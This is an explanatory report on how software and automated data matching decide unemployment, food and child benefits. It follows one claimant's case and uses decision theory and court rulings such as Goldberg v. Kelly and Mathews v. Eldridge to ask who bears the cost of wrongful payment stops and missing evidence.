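# Automated Decisions on Benefits, Wages and Leave, and Who Bears the Errors

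## What statutory entitlements are and how they are decided

A *statutory entitlement* is money, time off or a service that the law guarantees to anyone who meets set conditions. Examples are unemployment benefit, a state pension, disability care, the minimum wage and family leave. Government agencies decide claims to benefits and care, while employers decide what they owe in wages and leave each pay period. Both now use software for much of this work. It may calculate an amount, compare two databases, flag suspicious cases or summarise a claimant's letter. When the result is wrong, the person who was relying on the money often bears the loss.

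An entitlement differs from a favour or a commercial offer because the benefits agency must grant it when the legal conditions are met. A bank may refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it in full, and that person has no claim on the bank's money. *Dates of effect of claim determinations*, a guide to social security law from Australia's Department of Social Services, states that a claim "MUST" succeed (capitals in the original) if the decision-maker is satisfied that the person qualifies and the payment is payable.

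Under the first book of the German Social Code (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *SGB I*), people have a right to social benefits unless the legislature has left the decision to the agency's discretion. An entitlement arises as soon as the legal conditions are met, so the official's decision recognises a debt the state already owes, and a wrong refusal leaves that debt unpaid. When a benefit is discretionary, the person can demand only that officials use their discretion properly, and the benefit normally counts from the day they announce the decision.

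American courts reached a similar conclusion under the Constitution. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York residents who lost welfare payments without a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court called such benefits "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them" and suggested that they are more like property than a gratuity. Later courts looked at how much freedom the statute gave the agency to refuse benefits, according to the law review article *Maintaining Procedural Protections*.

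A benefit can be an entitlement even if its conditions are vague. In Colorado, a worker who quits over a pay cut may still get unemployment benefit if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker whose hourly rate fell from $35 to $25 in a place where the going rate was $32 to $38. An official has to ask whether everyone in the same job took the cut, and how the employer was doing financially. The official uses judgement to decide whether each condition is met, but if they all are, the official cannot refuse the benefit because the budget is tight.

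### Four kinds of system

Public argument about "algorithms" in welfare tends to run together four rather different kinds of software.

*Coded rules* are steps that programmers write out in advance, such as "if the claimant earned more than a certain sum last year, go on to the next test." The same inputs always give the same result. Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s worked this way, and as Afane and colleagues recount, they did well on clear-cut tests such as twenty weeks of employment and badly on anything uncertain. They had the advantage of stopping when a required fact was missing, but a programmer can just as easily write a rule that fills the gap with an assumption.

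A *data match* is a comparison of two sets of records to find where they disagree. An agency might compare its list of people on unemployment benefit with employers' reports of new hires. When two records conflict, the match cannot show which is right, or whether both are right and the conflict has an innocent explanation.

A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of how likely a case is to contain error or fraud. Analysts usually build one by looking through past cases for features associated with either. Speakers at a 2025 panel, summarised in The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*, gave the example of passwords that recur across many claims. A high score may justify reviewing a file, but it is not evidence of what the claimant did.

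*Language models* are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that can process and produce ordinary language. They can pull dates out of a letter, summarise an interview or draft a decision, which coded rules cannot do. But they have no built-in list of the facts a decision requires. When Afane and colleagues withheld a necessary fact from test cases, leading models usually still answered yes or no.

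Three cases dominate the debate about automated decision systems. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly across fortnights. Michigan's unemployment agency, using a system called MiDAS, falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often demanding back everything they had received.

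Little of this required advanced AI. Robodebt relied on data matching and averaging, and MiDAS on data matching and coded rules. The Dutch authority is a partial exception because it used a risk score to choose which files to check, but the demand for full repayment was a legal rule that officials could have applied by hand. Avoiding language models therefore does not protect a government from this kind of failure.

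### One claim from application to appeal

Suppose Carol Dunning, a cook in the United States, loses her job when a hotel closes its restaurant. She applies for unemployment insurance, which is run by the states. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a state receives federal money to run the programme only if its methods are "reasonably calculated to insure full payment of unemployment compensation when due" and it offers a fair hearing to anyone whose claim it denies.

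Carol applies through a web form. Software can check that she has filled in every box, answer questions about the process and ask follow-up questions. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini models to streamline how applicants submit information, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Coded rules can also calculate her weekly amount, but they depend on the wages employers report. According to the Missouri Department of Labor's *What happens when I file a new claim?*, the state's first notice to a claimant lists the wages each employer reported for each quarter. If Carol's state pays one twenty-sixth of her best quarter's wages, then $9,100 gives her $350 a week. If the hotel reported only $7,800, she will get $300, even though the software did the arithmetic correctly.

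The next step is to gather evidence. Carol has written that the restaurant closed, but the hotel has written that she quit. An adjudicator, the member of staff who decides eligibility, must interview both or ask them for documents. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, writing about a US Department of Labor research project, describe this fact-finding as a significant part of the job that can leave claimants waiting for weeks or months. Their project aimed to test whether a model could separate simple claims from those that need more facts. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* describes a tool, piloted in Colorado, that helps adjudicators identify missing or disputed facts and decide what to ask next. A system can also use *deferral*, which means withholding a decision until somebody obtains a named missing fact. In Carol's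 claim, that fact might be the date the restaurant closed.

The adjudicator must eventually make a determination, even if the hotel has never replied. The *burden of proof* is the legal rule that determines who loses if nobody establishes a fact. The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be before acting on a fact. Software can apply the wage test, set out a timeline, draft the notice or propose an outcome. If it proposes an outcome, it matters greatly whether the adjudicator has the power of *override*, meaning the power to replace the system's result with another. The state may also use *approve-only automation*, under which software may grant an entitlement but a person must make every *adverse decision*, meaning any decision to refuse, reduce, suspend, cancel, reclaim or penalise.

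Carol's adjudicator believes her, and payment starts at $350. Each week she certifies that she is able to work, available and looking for a job, and coded rules release the money. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), if a state cannot settle a doubt about an existing claimant's eligibility before the next payment is due, it must presume that the claimant is still eligible and keep paying. The Oregon Employment Department tells people to continue filing weekly claims during an investigation, because it will later pay only for the weeks they claimed on time.

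Carol signed her papers for a job at a café on 2 June and worked her first shift on 30 June. She claimed benefit until 30 June, but the café entered 2 June as her start date. In September, the later check compares her claim with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database, and shows an apparent four-week overlap between work and benefit, worth $1,400.

Under federal guidance, that result starts an inquiry. The state must verify the information independently, tell Carol about it and let her respond before it decides anything. A follow-up document from the U.S. Department of Labor adds that when the match uses the state's own wage records, staff must also contact the employer, or make reasonable attempts to, even though the employer supplied the figures. States may not use an automated system to determine overpayments without input from staff. Only staff may make findings of fraud,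 because those findings depend on credibility and intent. The department still lists the 2015 letter as active.

If the agency gets this wrong and decides that Carol was overpaid, it moves to *recovery*, which means taking back the alleged overpayment. Software can send the notice, set up instalments and deduct the sum from any benefit she claims in future. The consequences depend on how the agency classifies the debt. The Arizona Department of Economic Security, for instance, separates overpayments that were not the claimant's fault from those caused by an unintentional reporting mistake. A finding of fraud brings a federal minimum penalty of 15 percent, so Carol's $1,400 debt would become at least $1,610. The state may not begin recovery before an official determination, and where state law allows a waiver, it must first give her time to ask for one.

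Carol can appeal because the right to a hearing covers any determination that leaves a claimant worse off. She could have appealed earlier if the state had refused her claim in March. New Hampshire plans to use software to compile the record for such hearings. Nevada is going further with a Google-run tool for processing appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that a person must verify the tool's output and that disappointing accuracy had delayed its launch. Carol brings the café's rota and her first payslip to her hearing, and she wins the appeal.

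### Errors in two directions

An *error against the person* means the person gets less than the law provides or is billed for money they don't owe. An *error in the person's favour* means they get more than the law provides. Both kinds can occur at more than one stage of a claim, as variations on Carol's case show.

| When | Against the person | In the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| At application | The hotel under-reports her wages and she gets $300 a week instead of $350 | The hotel reports a bonus twice and she gets too much |
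| During payment | The agency logs a weekly form as late and withholds a payment she is due | She starts work and the payments carry on |
| Years later | The agency bills her for weeks in which she had no work | The agency drops a debt that she does owe |

The $50 shortfall in the first row would cost her $1,300 over 26 weeks, and it might go unnoticed unless she checked the wages on her notice. Some losses are even harder to detect, because a person who gives up on the web form has no decision to appeal. In a later letter about access, the U.S. Department of Labor noted that online and telephone filing had helped many claimants but could also keep people out. The letter reported that the recipiency rate, roughly the share of unemployed people who draw benefit, was 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, down from 40.1 percent twenty years earlier. Eligibility rules and labour market conditions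 also affect that rate, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to technology.

An error in the person's favour can later become a debt. Afane and colleagues describe how an agency approves a claim on thin evidence, pays it, finds the mistake and reclaims the money from somebody who may have spent it in good faith. This report counts collecting an overpayment as an error against the person only if the overpayment never existed, however painful it is to repay a real one.

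Correcting a wrong decision does not always undo the harm. The guide from Australia's Department of Social Services gives an example in which officials reject a claim on 5 May, the person seeks a review on 11 August, and the claim then succeeds. Because the request came more than 13 weeks after the rejection, payment runs only from August, and the person loses fourteen weeks of money despite having been entitled to it all along.

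### Who holds the records

In benefits, the evidence is scattered. The state holds the claim file, the payment history and whatever it can draw from tax offices and wage databases. The claimant holds payslips, messages from a former manager, a list of job applications and a memory of what happened. Employers hold some too, which is why Carol's case depended on a date that a café typed into a form. The state can search its records in seconds and keep them for many years, while claimants may have thrown theirs away long before anyone asks for them.

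US federal law requires employers to keep records of hours and pay, so the employer holds the main evidence of how much it owes in wages. A worker who suspects that a time clock has cut minutes from each shift may have only a notebook or a few photographs to set against the company's log. HR Dive reported that the Labor Department, under the Biden administration, told its wage inspectors that employers remain responsible for complying with federal labour law when automated systems track hours. Under that guidance the employer is liable for a shortfall, but the worker still has to discover it.

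## Unequal costs of error and how sure a decision must be

Records are scattered and often conflict, so an official deciding whether to stop a payment can rarely be certain that the person has no right to it. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm comes from wrongly stopping a payment and from wrongly continuing one, and a short calculation shows how.

Let *p* be the probability that the person is not entitled. Let *D* be the cost of wrongly stopping payment to someone who is entitled, and *W* the cost of wrongly paying someone who is not. Stopping does harm only if the person was entitled after all, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Paying does harm only if the person was not entitled, so its expected cost is p × W. Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × D is less than p × W, which rearranges to:

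p > D / (D + W)

Suppose a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, so that D = 9 and W = 1. The threshold is then 9/10, so an official who is 80 percent sure that a claim is bad should still pay it. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while paying has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The units don't matter, since D = 900 and W = 100 would give the same threshold.

The idea comes from the theory of trials. John Kaplan, an American law professor, proposed an equivalent rule for verdicts in 1968. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives it, a jury should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the expected harm of convicting an innocent one. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, calculates that if a false conviction is ten times as bad as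 a false acquittal, the probability of guilt must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, to justify convicting. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to donated kidneys.

American civil courts ordinarily require only that a claim be more likely true than not. This is a threshold of one half, which the formula gives when D and W are equal. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) documents that courts and textbooks usually defend this threshold by asserting that a mistake against one side is no worse than a mistake against the other. That is plausible enough when two companies dispute an invoice, but much less so when one side is a state treasury and the other is a tenant with no savings.

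### What a flag is worth

The formula requires an estimate of p, and people tend to estimate it poorly when a machine has flagged a claim. Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 claims are wrong, and a detector catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and falsely flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Not entitled | Entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
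| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are right, or about 27 percent. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 49 entitled people for every one who is not, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. A flag like this may justify questioning a claim, but it is far too weak to justify stopping payment. When D = 9, stopping every flagged payment would cost 44,100, because 4,900 would be stopped wrongly, while paying all the flagged claims would cost 1,800.

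The strength of the evidence is different from the final probability. Statisticians measure strength with the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as the power of information to support one hypothesis over another. Here the ratio is 18, because the system flags 90 percent of people who are not entitled and 5 percent of those who are. But the odds that a person is not entitled start at 1 to 49, so a flag raises them only to 18 to 49. To reach the 0.9 threshold (odds of 9 to 1), the agency would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 441. A detector that still caught 90 percent of bad claims could then falsely flag only about 0.2 percent of good ones.

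Kaplow's rule for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, uses the same quantities. It multiplies the number of people of each type by the chance that evidence of a given strength turns up for them and by what is at stake. An agency that knows only its detector's accuracy still lacks the number of people of each type and the stakes.

### What a wrongful stop costs

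If a state withholds $350 that it owes Carol and pays it a month later, its accounts balance, but Carol may still be worse off because she paid a late fee on her rent or borrowed at high interest in the meantime. D therefore depends heavily on whether the person has savings.

The best evidence on this comes from delayed payments. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the COVID-19 Pandemic* measured unemployed households' spending while they waited for benefits in 2020. Households that waited two months cut their spending by 20 percent compared with people in work, while those paid soon after losing their jobs showed no relative fall.

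In November 2025, a government shutdown delayed payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. According to the Nutrition Policy Institute's *November 2025 SNAP Benefit Disruption* (2025), the federal government had never before been late in funding these benefits. Millions of households went more than two weeks without them. Propel's *Lasting impact* (2025) surveyed more than 8,900 SNAP households. As benefits lapsed, 72 percent said they lacked the food or money to meet basic needs, and 49 percent still said so after the payment arrived. Between 34 and 41 percent had put off essential bills, and some were paying penalties for it. Propel makes an app for benefit recipients and is not a neutral research body, and many of these households would have been short of money in any month. Still, the gap between 72 and 49 percent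 is large, and *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown* also found immediate hardship and emotional strain among caregivers in South Carolina.

Longer losses of benefits can do damage that later payments cannot repair. In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022) studied young people who lost Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled people on low incomes, when they reached adulthood. Removal raised their annual likelihood of incarceration by 60 percent over the next two decades, and the effect persisted even as the difference in benefit receipt faded. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study attributes this pattern to the loss of income in early adulthood, which suggests that restoring the money years later would have been too late. The cost of policing and imprisonment nearly offset the savings to taxpayers, so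 the public can bear part of D.

Money troubles affect health too, though the evidence is less uniform. In *Does capping social security harm health?*, Reeves, Fransham and colleagues (2021) used data on about 900,000 people and found that after the UK lowered its cap on total household benefits in 2016, depression or anxiety rose by 2.6 percentage points among people at risk of being capped, compared with people at low risk. In *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Mortality*, Black, French and colleagues studied Americans who applied for disability benefits, using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom approve more claims than others. But they found that winning benefits raised the death rate over ten years by 2.8 percentage points for borderline applicants, while it lowered the rate for people with clearer claims.

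These studies measure the effect of losing or not receiving the money, which is the larger part of D, but none of them isolates mistaken decisions. The cap was lawful, and many of the young people removed from disability benefit presumably failed the adult test. The studies don't support a figure as exact as nine to one, and Black and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that D is the same for everyone.

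Besides the penalty, a finding of fraud may lose the person a job or the trust of neighbours. On Günther's account, the required probability rises with the severity of the undeserved punishment, so an agency should need more evidence to call Carol a fraud than to stop her payments. American law already tends to require more evidence for fraud. The MIT notes give fraud findings as an example of a civil matter in which courts ask for "clear and convincing" evidence. If that phrase means a probability of about 75 percent, a figure Kaplow mentions as a loose convention, the standard implies that a false finding is three times as bad as a missed one.

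### What a wrongful payment costs

W includes the public money lost, less whatever the state later recovers. It also includes damage to trust, since voters may stop supporting a scheme they believe pays the wrong people. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) reported that almost 11 percent of SNAP payments contain errors, nearly double the limit set by Congress. That rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, and most errors of either kind need not involve fraud, but a headline figure that high is politically damaging whatever its causes.

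Wrongful stops can damage trust as well, so trust belongs on both sides of the calculation.

The threshold also depends on whether the budget is fixed. If a city has a fixed hardship fund, each wrong payment leaves less for the next applicant, who may go without food. W then includes a loss much like D, and the threshold falls towards one half. A statutory entitlement is different, because the agency must pay everyone who qualifies. Wrong payments may still lead a legislature to tighten the rules later, but they don't directly take Carol's benefit away.

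The agency choosing the threshold also doesn't bear all the harm from its errors. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how a body that has to pay for each approval may guard less carefully against wrong denials, which harm applicants and society, than against wrong awards. Suppose an agency bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrongful stop. It will act as if D were 0.9 instead of 9, and its threshold will drop from 0.9 to about 0.47. The bias can also run the other way if the agency expects many complaints about refusals. The paper recommends disclosing error rates in both directions so that outsiders can ask the reason for any imbalance.

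SNAP creates such an incentive. Under the cost-sharing rules described in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a state whose payment error rate goes just above 6 percent must pay 5 percent of its annual benefits. For a state near that line, a few more wrong payments could be extremely expensive. Wrongly refusing an eligible household does not raise the rate, which covers only households that receive benefits. The penalty moves a cost from the federal government to the state, so it raises W for the state's managers without making a wrong payment more harmful to society.

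### Asking before stopping

Besides paying or stopping payment, the official can usually ask for evidence. The cost of asking, *K*, includes staff time, the claimant's effort and any money wrongly paid while the official waits. If the answer settles the matter, asking is better than paying when K is less than p × W, and better than stopping when K is less than (1 − p) × D. Asking is therefore the best choice when p lies between K/W and 1 − K/D.

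With D = 9, W = 1 and K = 0.2, that range runs from 0.2 to about 0.98. For a flagged claim with p = 0.27, the expected costs are 0.27 for paying without asking, about 6.6 for stopping and 0.2 for asking. Asking has the lowest expected cost, but only slightly lower than paying without asking. If K rose to 0.3, the official should keep paying without asking.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The physician should test only when the probability of disease falls between the two. The model treats a test result as either positive or negative. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that this leads to too little testing when results can be more or less strongly positive or negative.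 Claimants' replies also vary in strength, since a signed payslip is stronger evidence than a recollection over the phone. The simple model may therefore understate the value of asking claimants.

Suspending payments while the official waits counts as stopping them, even if the agency calls it temporary, so the same threshold applies. Suppose Carol was still claiming $350 a week when a match suggested that she had started at the café, and the inquiry took two weeks. With p = 0.27, continuing to pay would lose the state about $190 on average. Suspending her payments would avoid that loss but carry a 73 percent risk of leaving an unemployed cook without two weeks' income. At the nine-to-one weighting, that risk is equivalent to a loss of about $4,600, much more than the expected loss from continuing to pay.

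In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), compared Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find families who seemed to have moved abroad. At first it suspended payments immediately, without telling people beforehand, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The travel data included flights booked but never taken. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. It reports that HMRC eventually found about 9,600 families ineligible and about 13,700 wrongly suspended. With those figures, p, the share of these families who were ineligible, was about 0.41, and suspending everyone at once made sense only if a wrongful suspension did less than about 70 percent as much harm as a wrongful payment. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons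 from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the 23,794 enquiries in the scheme's first rollout produced estimated gross savings of £60 million. HMRC put the return at 14 to 1, compared with the minimum of 3 to 1 that the government usually expects from such work. HMRC also had to handle more than 22,500 calls, and the National Audit Office concluded that the savings had taken more effort than planned and had harmed public trust. A high ratio of savings to spending can leave out what happened to families who missed a payment.

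The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported that HMRC would now give flagged families a month to confirm that they still lived in the UK before suspending payments, and that it had promised to shorten its 70-question form. Had HMRC done this from the start, it would probably still have saved most of the £60 million, since families who had really left would have lost their payments a month later. HMRC apologised to those it had wrongly suspended and backdated their money.

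But asking people for information can also cause them to lose benefits. SNAP households must periodically prove that they are still eligible, and *Program Recertification Costs* compared cases assigned to interviews earlier and later in the month. Later interviews left less time to rebook a missed appointment, and households given them were over 20 percent less likely to recertify. Those that failed for this reason lost an average of $600 over the following year, and a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. Unrath studied a requirement for SNAP households to file quarterly reports and concluded that removing it improved welfare, because the checks cost more to administer than they saved through better targeting.

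Reassessment may also harm people's health. *UK Welfare Reform and Mental Health* cites a study that associated every 10,000 reassessments of people's capacity to work with six additional suicides and 2,700 more reported cases of mental ill-health. The association doesn't prove that reassessment caused the harm, and some of it may come from losing the benefit afterwards, but K clearly includes more than the cost of postage. An agency that sends a long form to everyone its software flags can do a lot of damage even if it doesn't formally stop any payments.

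Better software might reduce K. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulated reviews of cases before payment. Staff checked the cases flagged by AI first, then searched the others for errors the AI had missed. Reaching the penalty threshold by choosing cases on risk alone cost a median of about seven times as much, across the 25 jurisdictions where both methods could reach it. These figures cover staff time but not the burden on claimants, which automation can increase. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) studied Indiana, where IBM ran an automated system for welfare claims, and found that enrolment fell more in poorer counties. Among existing recipients, the system screened out the needier ones. Much of the fall in enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, lasted after the state scrapped the system.

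### Objections to weighing the errors

Many people doubt that a missed meal and a lost tax dollar can be measured on one scale. Kaplan's rule drew this objection early on. *Decision theory and standards of proof* (1981) recounts his dispute with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and the view of some critics that mathematical precision conflicts with the legal system's core values. The approach has to assign numbers to harms and compare them between people, according to the MIT notes.

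The objection is right that nobody can show that D is 9 and not 7, but in many cases the decision doesn't depend on the exact number. With flags that are right 27 percent of the time, stopping payments makes sense only if a wrongful stop is less than about 37 percent as bad as a wrongful payment. Someone who refuses to put a number on the harm of hunger can still reject that ratio. Any threshold also implies a comparison between the two errors, even if nobody at the agency made one. An agency that stops payments when a flag is 50 percent likely to be right is treating the two errors as equally bad.

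Tribe and others also objected that Kaplan counted the costs of mistakes but ignored the value of correct decisions. Kaplow's approach largely avoids this problem because it needs only the difference between the two possible outcomes for each type of person. D is then how much worse off everyone is when an entitled person's payment stops than when it continues.

If a large enough saving could outweigh any harm, the formula might justify cutting off someone the agency knows is entitled. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes ruling out any use of AI that breaches minimum rights and weighing costs only among the remaining options. The proposal is conceptual and has no data, but it fits statutory entitlements well. The law already requires that an entitled person be paid, so the formula should only help officials decide when the facts are in doubt.

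Small wrong payments add up, but so do wrongful stops. Going from one claim to 100,000 multiplies both by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change, as Kaplow notes of high stakes in criminal trials. The total does matter when deciding how much to spend on better records and quicker checks. If 2,000 wrong payments cost millions, a detector with fewer false flags may be well worth paying for.

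Deterrence is harder to answer because it means p isn't fixed. If people learn that an agency always pays doubtful claims, more of them may file false ones. Kaplow makes this his central criticism of ordinary standards of proof. He argues that when a penalty is meant to influence behaviour, the right threshold depends on how many harmful acts it deters and how many harmless ones it discourages, and it may be far above or below one half. Stricter proof can even increase the number of innocent people punished, because if it leads to more wrongdoing, investigators open more cases and more innocent people get caught up in them.

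The argument applies more to penalties than to the decision to stop a payment, which is mainly about what happens next. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately, and his analysis of them is close to the simple formula. He also describes a counterpart to deterrence, which he calls chilling. Eligible people may not claim at all if they fear an unfounded debt. False accusations can also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to be honest if they may be punished anyway. In an experiment by Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), punishing the innocent undermined deterrence more than letting the guilty go. Laboratory subjects aren't benefit claimants, but the same reasoning applies. Asking before stopping a payment probably weakens deterrence only a little, since someone who is cheating still loses the payments, and may face a penalty, once the evidence comes in.

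## Burden of proof: who loses when evidence is missing

Asking for evidence before stopping a payment helps only if somebody can supply it. The café may have closed, or the bank may have deleted statements that old. The official still has to decide, and somebody will bear the cost of the missing evidence, even if nobody is at fault.

### Three different burdens

People use "burden of proof" to mean three things. The *duty to produce evidence* determines who has to find the document or answer the question. The *burden of proof* proper determines who loses if the fact is still unproved after everyone has looked. The *interim loss* falls on whoever goes without the money until the final decision.

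These burdens can fall on different parties. An agency may have the burden of proving that Carol was working, but if it can demand her payslips and suspend her benefit while she looks for them, she has the duty to produce evidence and bears the interim loss.

Statutes differ, but commonly the claimant has to prove a new claim, while the agency has to justify changing an award or collecting a debt. Suppose Carol has lost the only copy of a payslip that would settle the matter. Under this rule, she loses if she is making a new claim, and the agency loses if it is trying to change her award or collect a debt.

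| Stage | What the payslip would settle | Who must prove it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether Carol earned enough to qualify | Carol | The agency refuses her claim |
| Review | Whether she has gone back to work | The agency | Her payments continue |
| Recovery | Whether she was working in a month it paid her for | The agency | She owes nothing |

Carol's honesty and disorganisation are the same in every row. Some schemes leave the burden of proof on the person throughout, and in those she could also lose at review.

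British judges have linked the duty to produce evidence to who can get it. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a man in Northern Ireland claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral, and his right to it depended partly on whether his estranged siblings were receiving benefits. The House of Lords held that claimants must supply the information they can, but the department must trace information available to it and not to them.

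### How software moves the burden

An agency can shift these burdens without a change in the law. An official who finds a fact missing can put the file aside and make a phone call, but a program needs an instruction for what to do. Whoever writes that instruction decides who loses when the fact is missing, perhaps without realising it.

The simplest way to shift the burden of proof onto the person affected is to treat a discrepancy as a finding. If a mismatch between two databases leads straight to a suspension or a bill, the person has to disprove it, even where the statute requires the agency to prove its case. Australia's Robodebt scheme shifted the burden this way.

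Agencies can also treat silence as an admission. They send a letter with a deadline, and if no reply arrives, the program records the suspicion as confirmed. Silence is some evidence, since a person who is cheating may prefer not to answer. Suppose that 90 percent of people who are not entitled ignore the letter, and so do 30 percent of those who are. If 27 percent of flagged claims were bad, as in the earlier example, then about 52 percent of those that get no reply were bad. That is still far below the 90 percent needed to justify stopping payment when a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment. Silence alone would be enough only if fewer than about 4 percent of entitled people failed to reply, which is unlikely when some may have moved house or fallen ill.

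Lastly, cheap storage lets an agency reopen cases from years ago and ask people for records that it could obtain more easily itself.

### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

In 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit for families whose travel data showed a departure but no return, because it inferred that they had emigrated. The benefit normally runs out after eight weeks living outside the UK, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

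A traveller's return can be missing from the data for many innocent reasons. The BBC spoke to Eve Craven, who lost her benefit after five days in New York with her son. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes Simon Pilbrow, who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. HMRC later told him it had no record of his return. The Detail also reported that families in Northern Ireland often take cheaper flights through Dublin, and no passport officer records them driving home across the border. According to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, another mother never travelled because she was in hospital with sepsis, but the data put her on a flight she hadn't checked in for.

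These families had to prove that they still lived in Britain. HMRC asked Pilbrow to complete a 12-page form. He knew he had come home, but few people keep a boarding pass for two years to prove it. HMRC had payroll tax records that would show whether a parent was working in the UK. *HMRC's Process for Suspending Child Benefit Criticised*, by Pie.tax, a company that sells tax services, reports that HMRC's pilot had used UK tax information as well as travel data. HMRC dropped some of these checks in the wider rollout to save time, according to correspondence from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks.

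By The Detail's figures, about 59 percent of the suspensions that HMRC had resolved were wrong, and another 500 were still open. Even the National Audit Office's lower count of wrong suspensions is a third of the total. An early count found only about 3,600 families still eligible, so by The Detail's figures most of the errors came to light later. Pie.tax's *HMRC Reviews Suspension Of 23,500 Child Benefit Claims* quotes HMRC as having meanwhile said it was confident that most of the suspensions were accurate.

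HMRC has promised to check travel data against payroll records, as well as giving families a month to reply. During that month, the Treasury bears the loss instead of the family. The payroll check makes HMRC responsible for producing some of the evidence, although it can't help a parent who has no job. A family that misses the letter can still lose its money, because not replying still counts against it. The Detail reports that the scheme is due to resume despite continuing concerns about the travel data.

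### Hearings before benefits stop

American constitutional law has dealt mainly with the interim loss. Under the New York City procedure challenged in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, caseworkers had to discuss their doubts with a recipient, who then had seven days to request a review by a senior official and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, aid stopped immediately. A full hearing came afterwards, with back pay for anyone who won. State rules required that hearing within ten working days of a request, but officials conceded in court that they did not keep to the time limits. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he maintained that he didn't use drugs.

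The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first. Stopping welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A person in that position also has to spend the day finding food when they need to be preparing their case. The Court required:

- notice of the reasons, in time to respond
- a chance to speak in person and to question opposing witnesses
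- a lawyer, if the recipient can get one
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision
- a decision that gives reasons and rests on the evidence at the hearing

The government must also disclose the evidence it uses, so that the person can show it is untrue. A family accused based on travel data, for example, would have to be shown the travel record.

The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to go on paying money that it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants exhaustively before accepting them, leaving needy people destitute for longer. This is a serious objection, because an agency that bears the loss during a review has a reason to shift it onto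 people who are still applying.

Black complained too that the majority's weighing of interests gave no indication of "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later the Court struck a different one. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. His benefits stopped without a hearing. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote the majority opinion upholding this procedure. Courts must consider three factors:

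1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the safeguards

The test resembles the calculation for stopping a payment. An extra safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from wrongful stops than it costs, though judges estimate most of these quantities without numbers.

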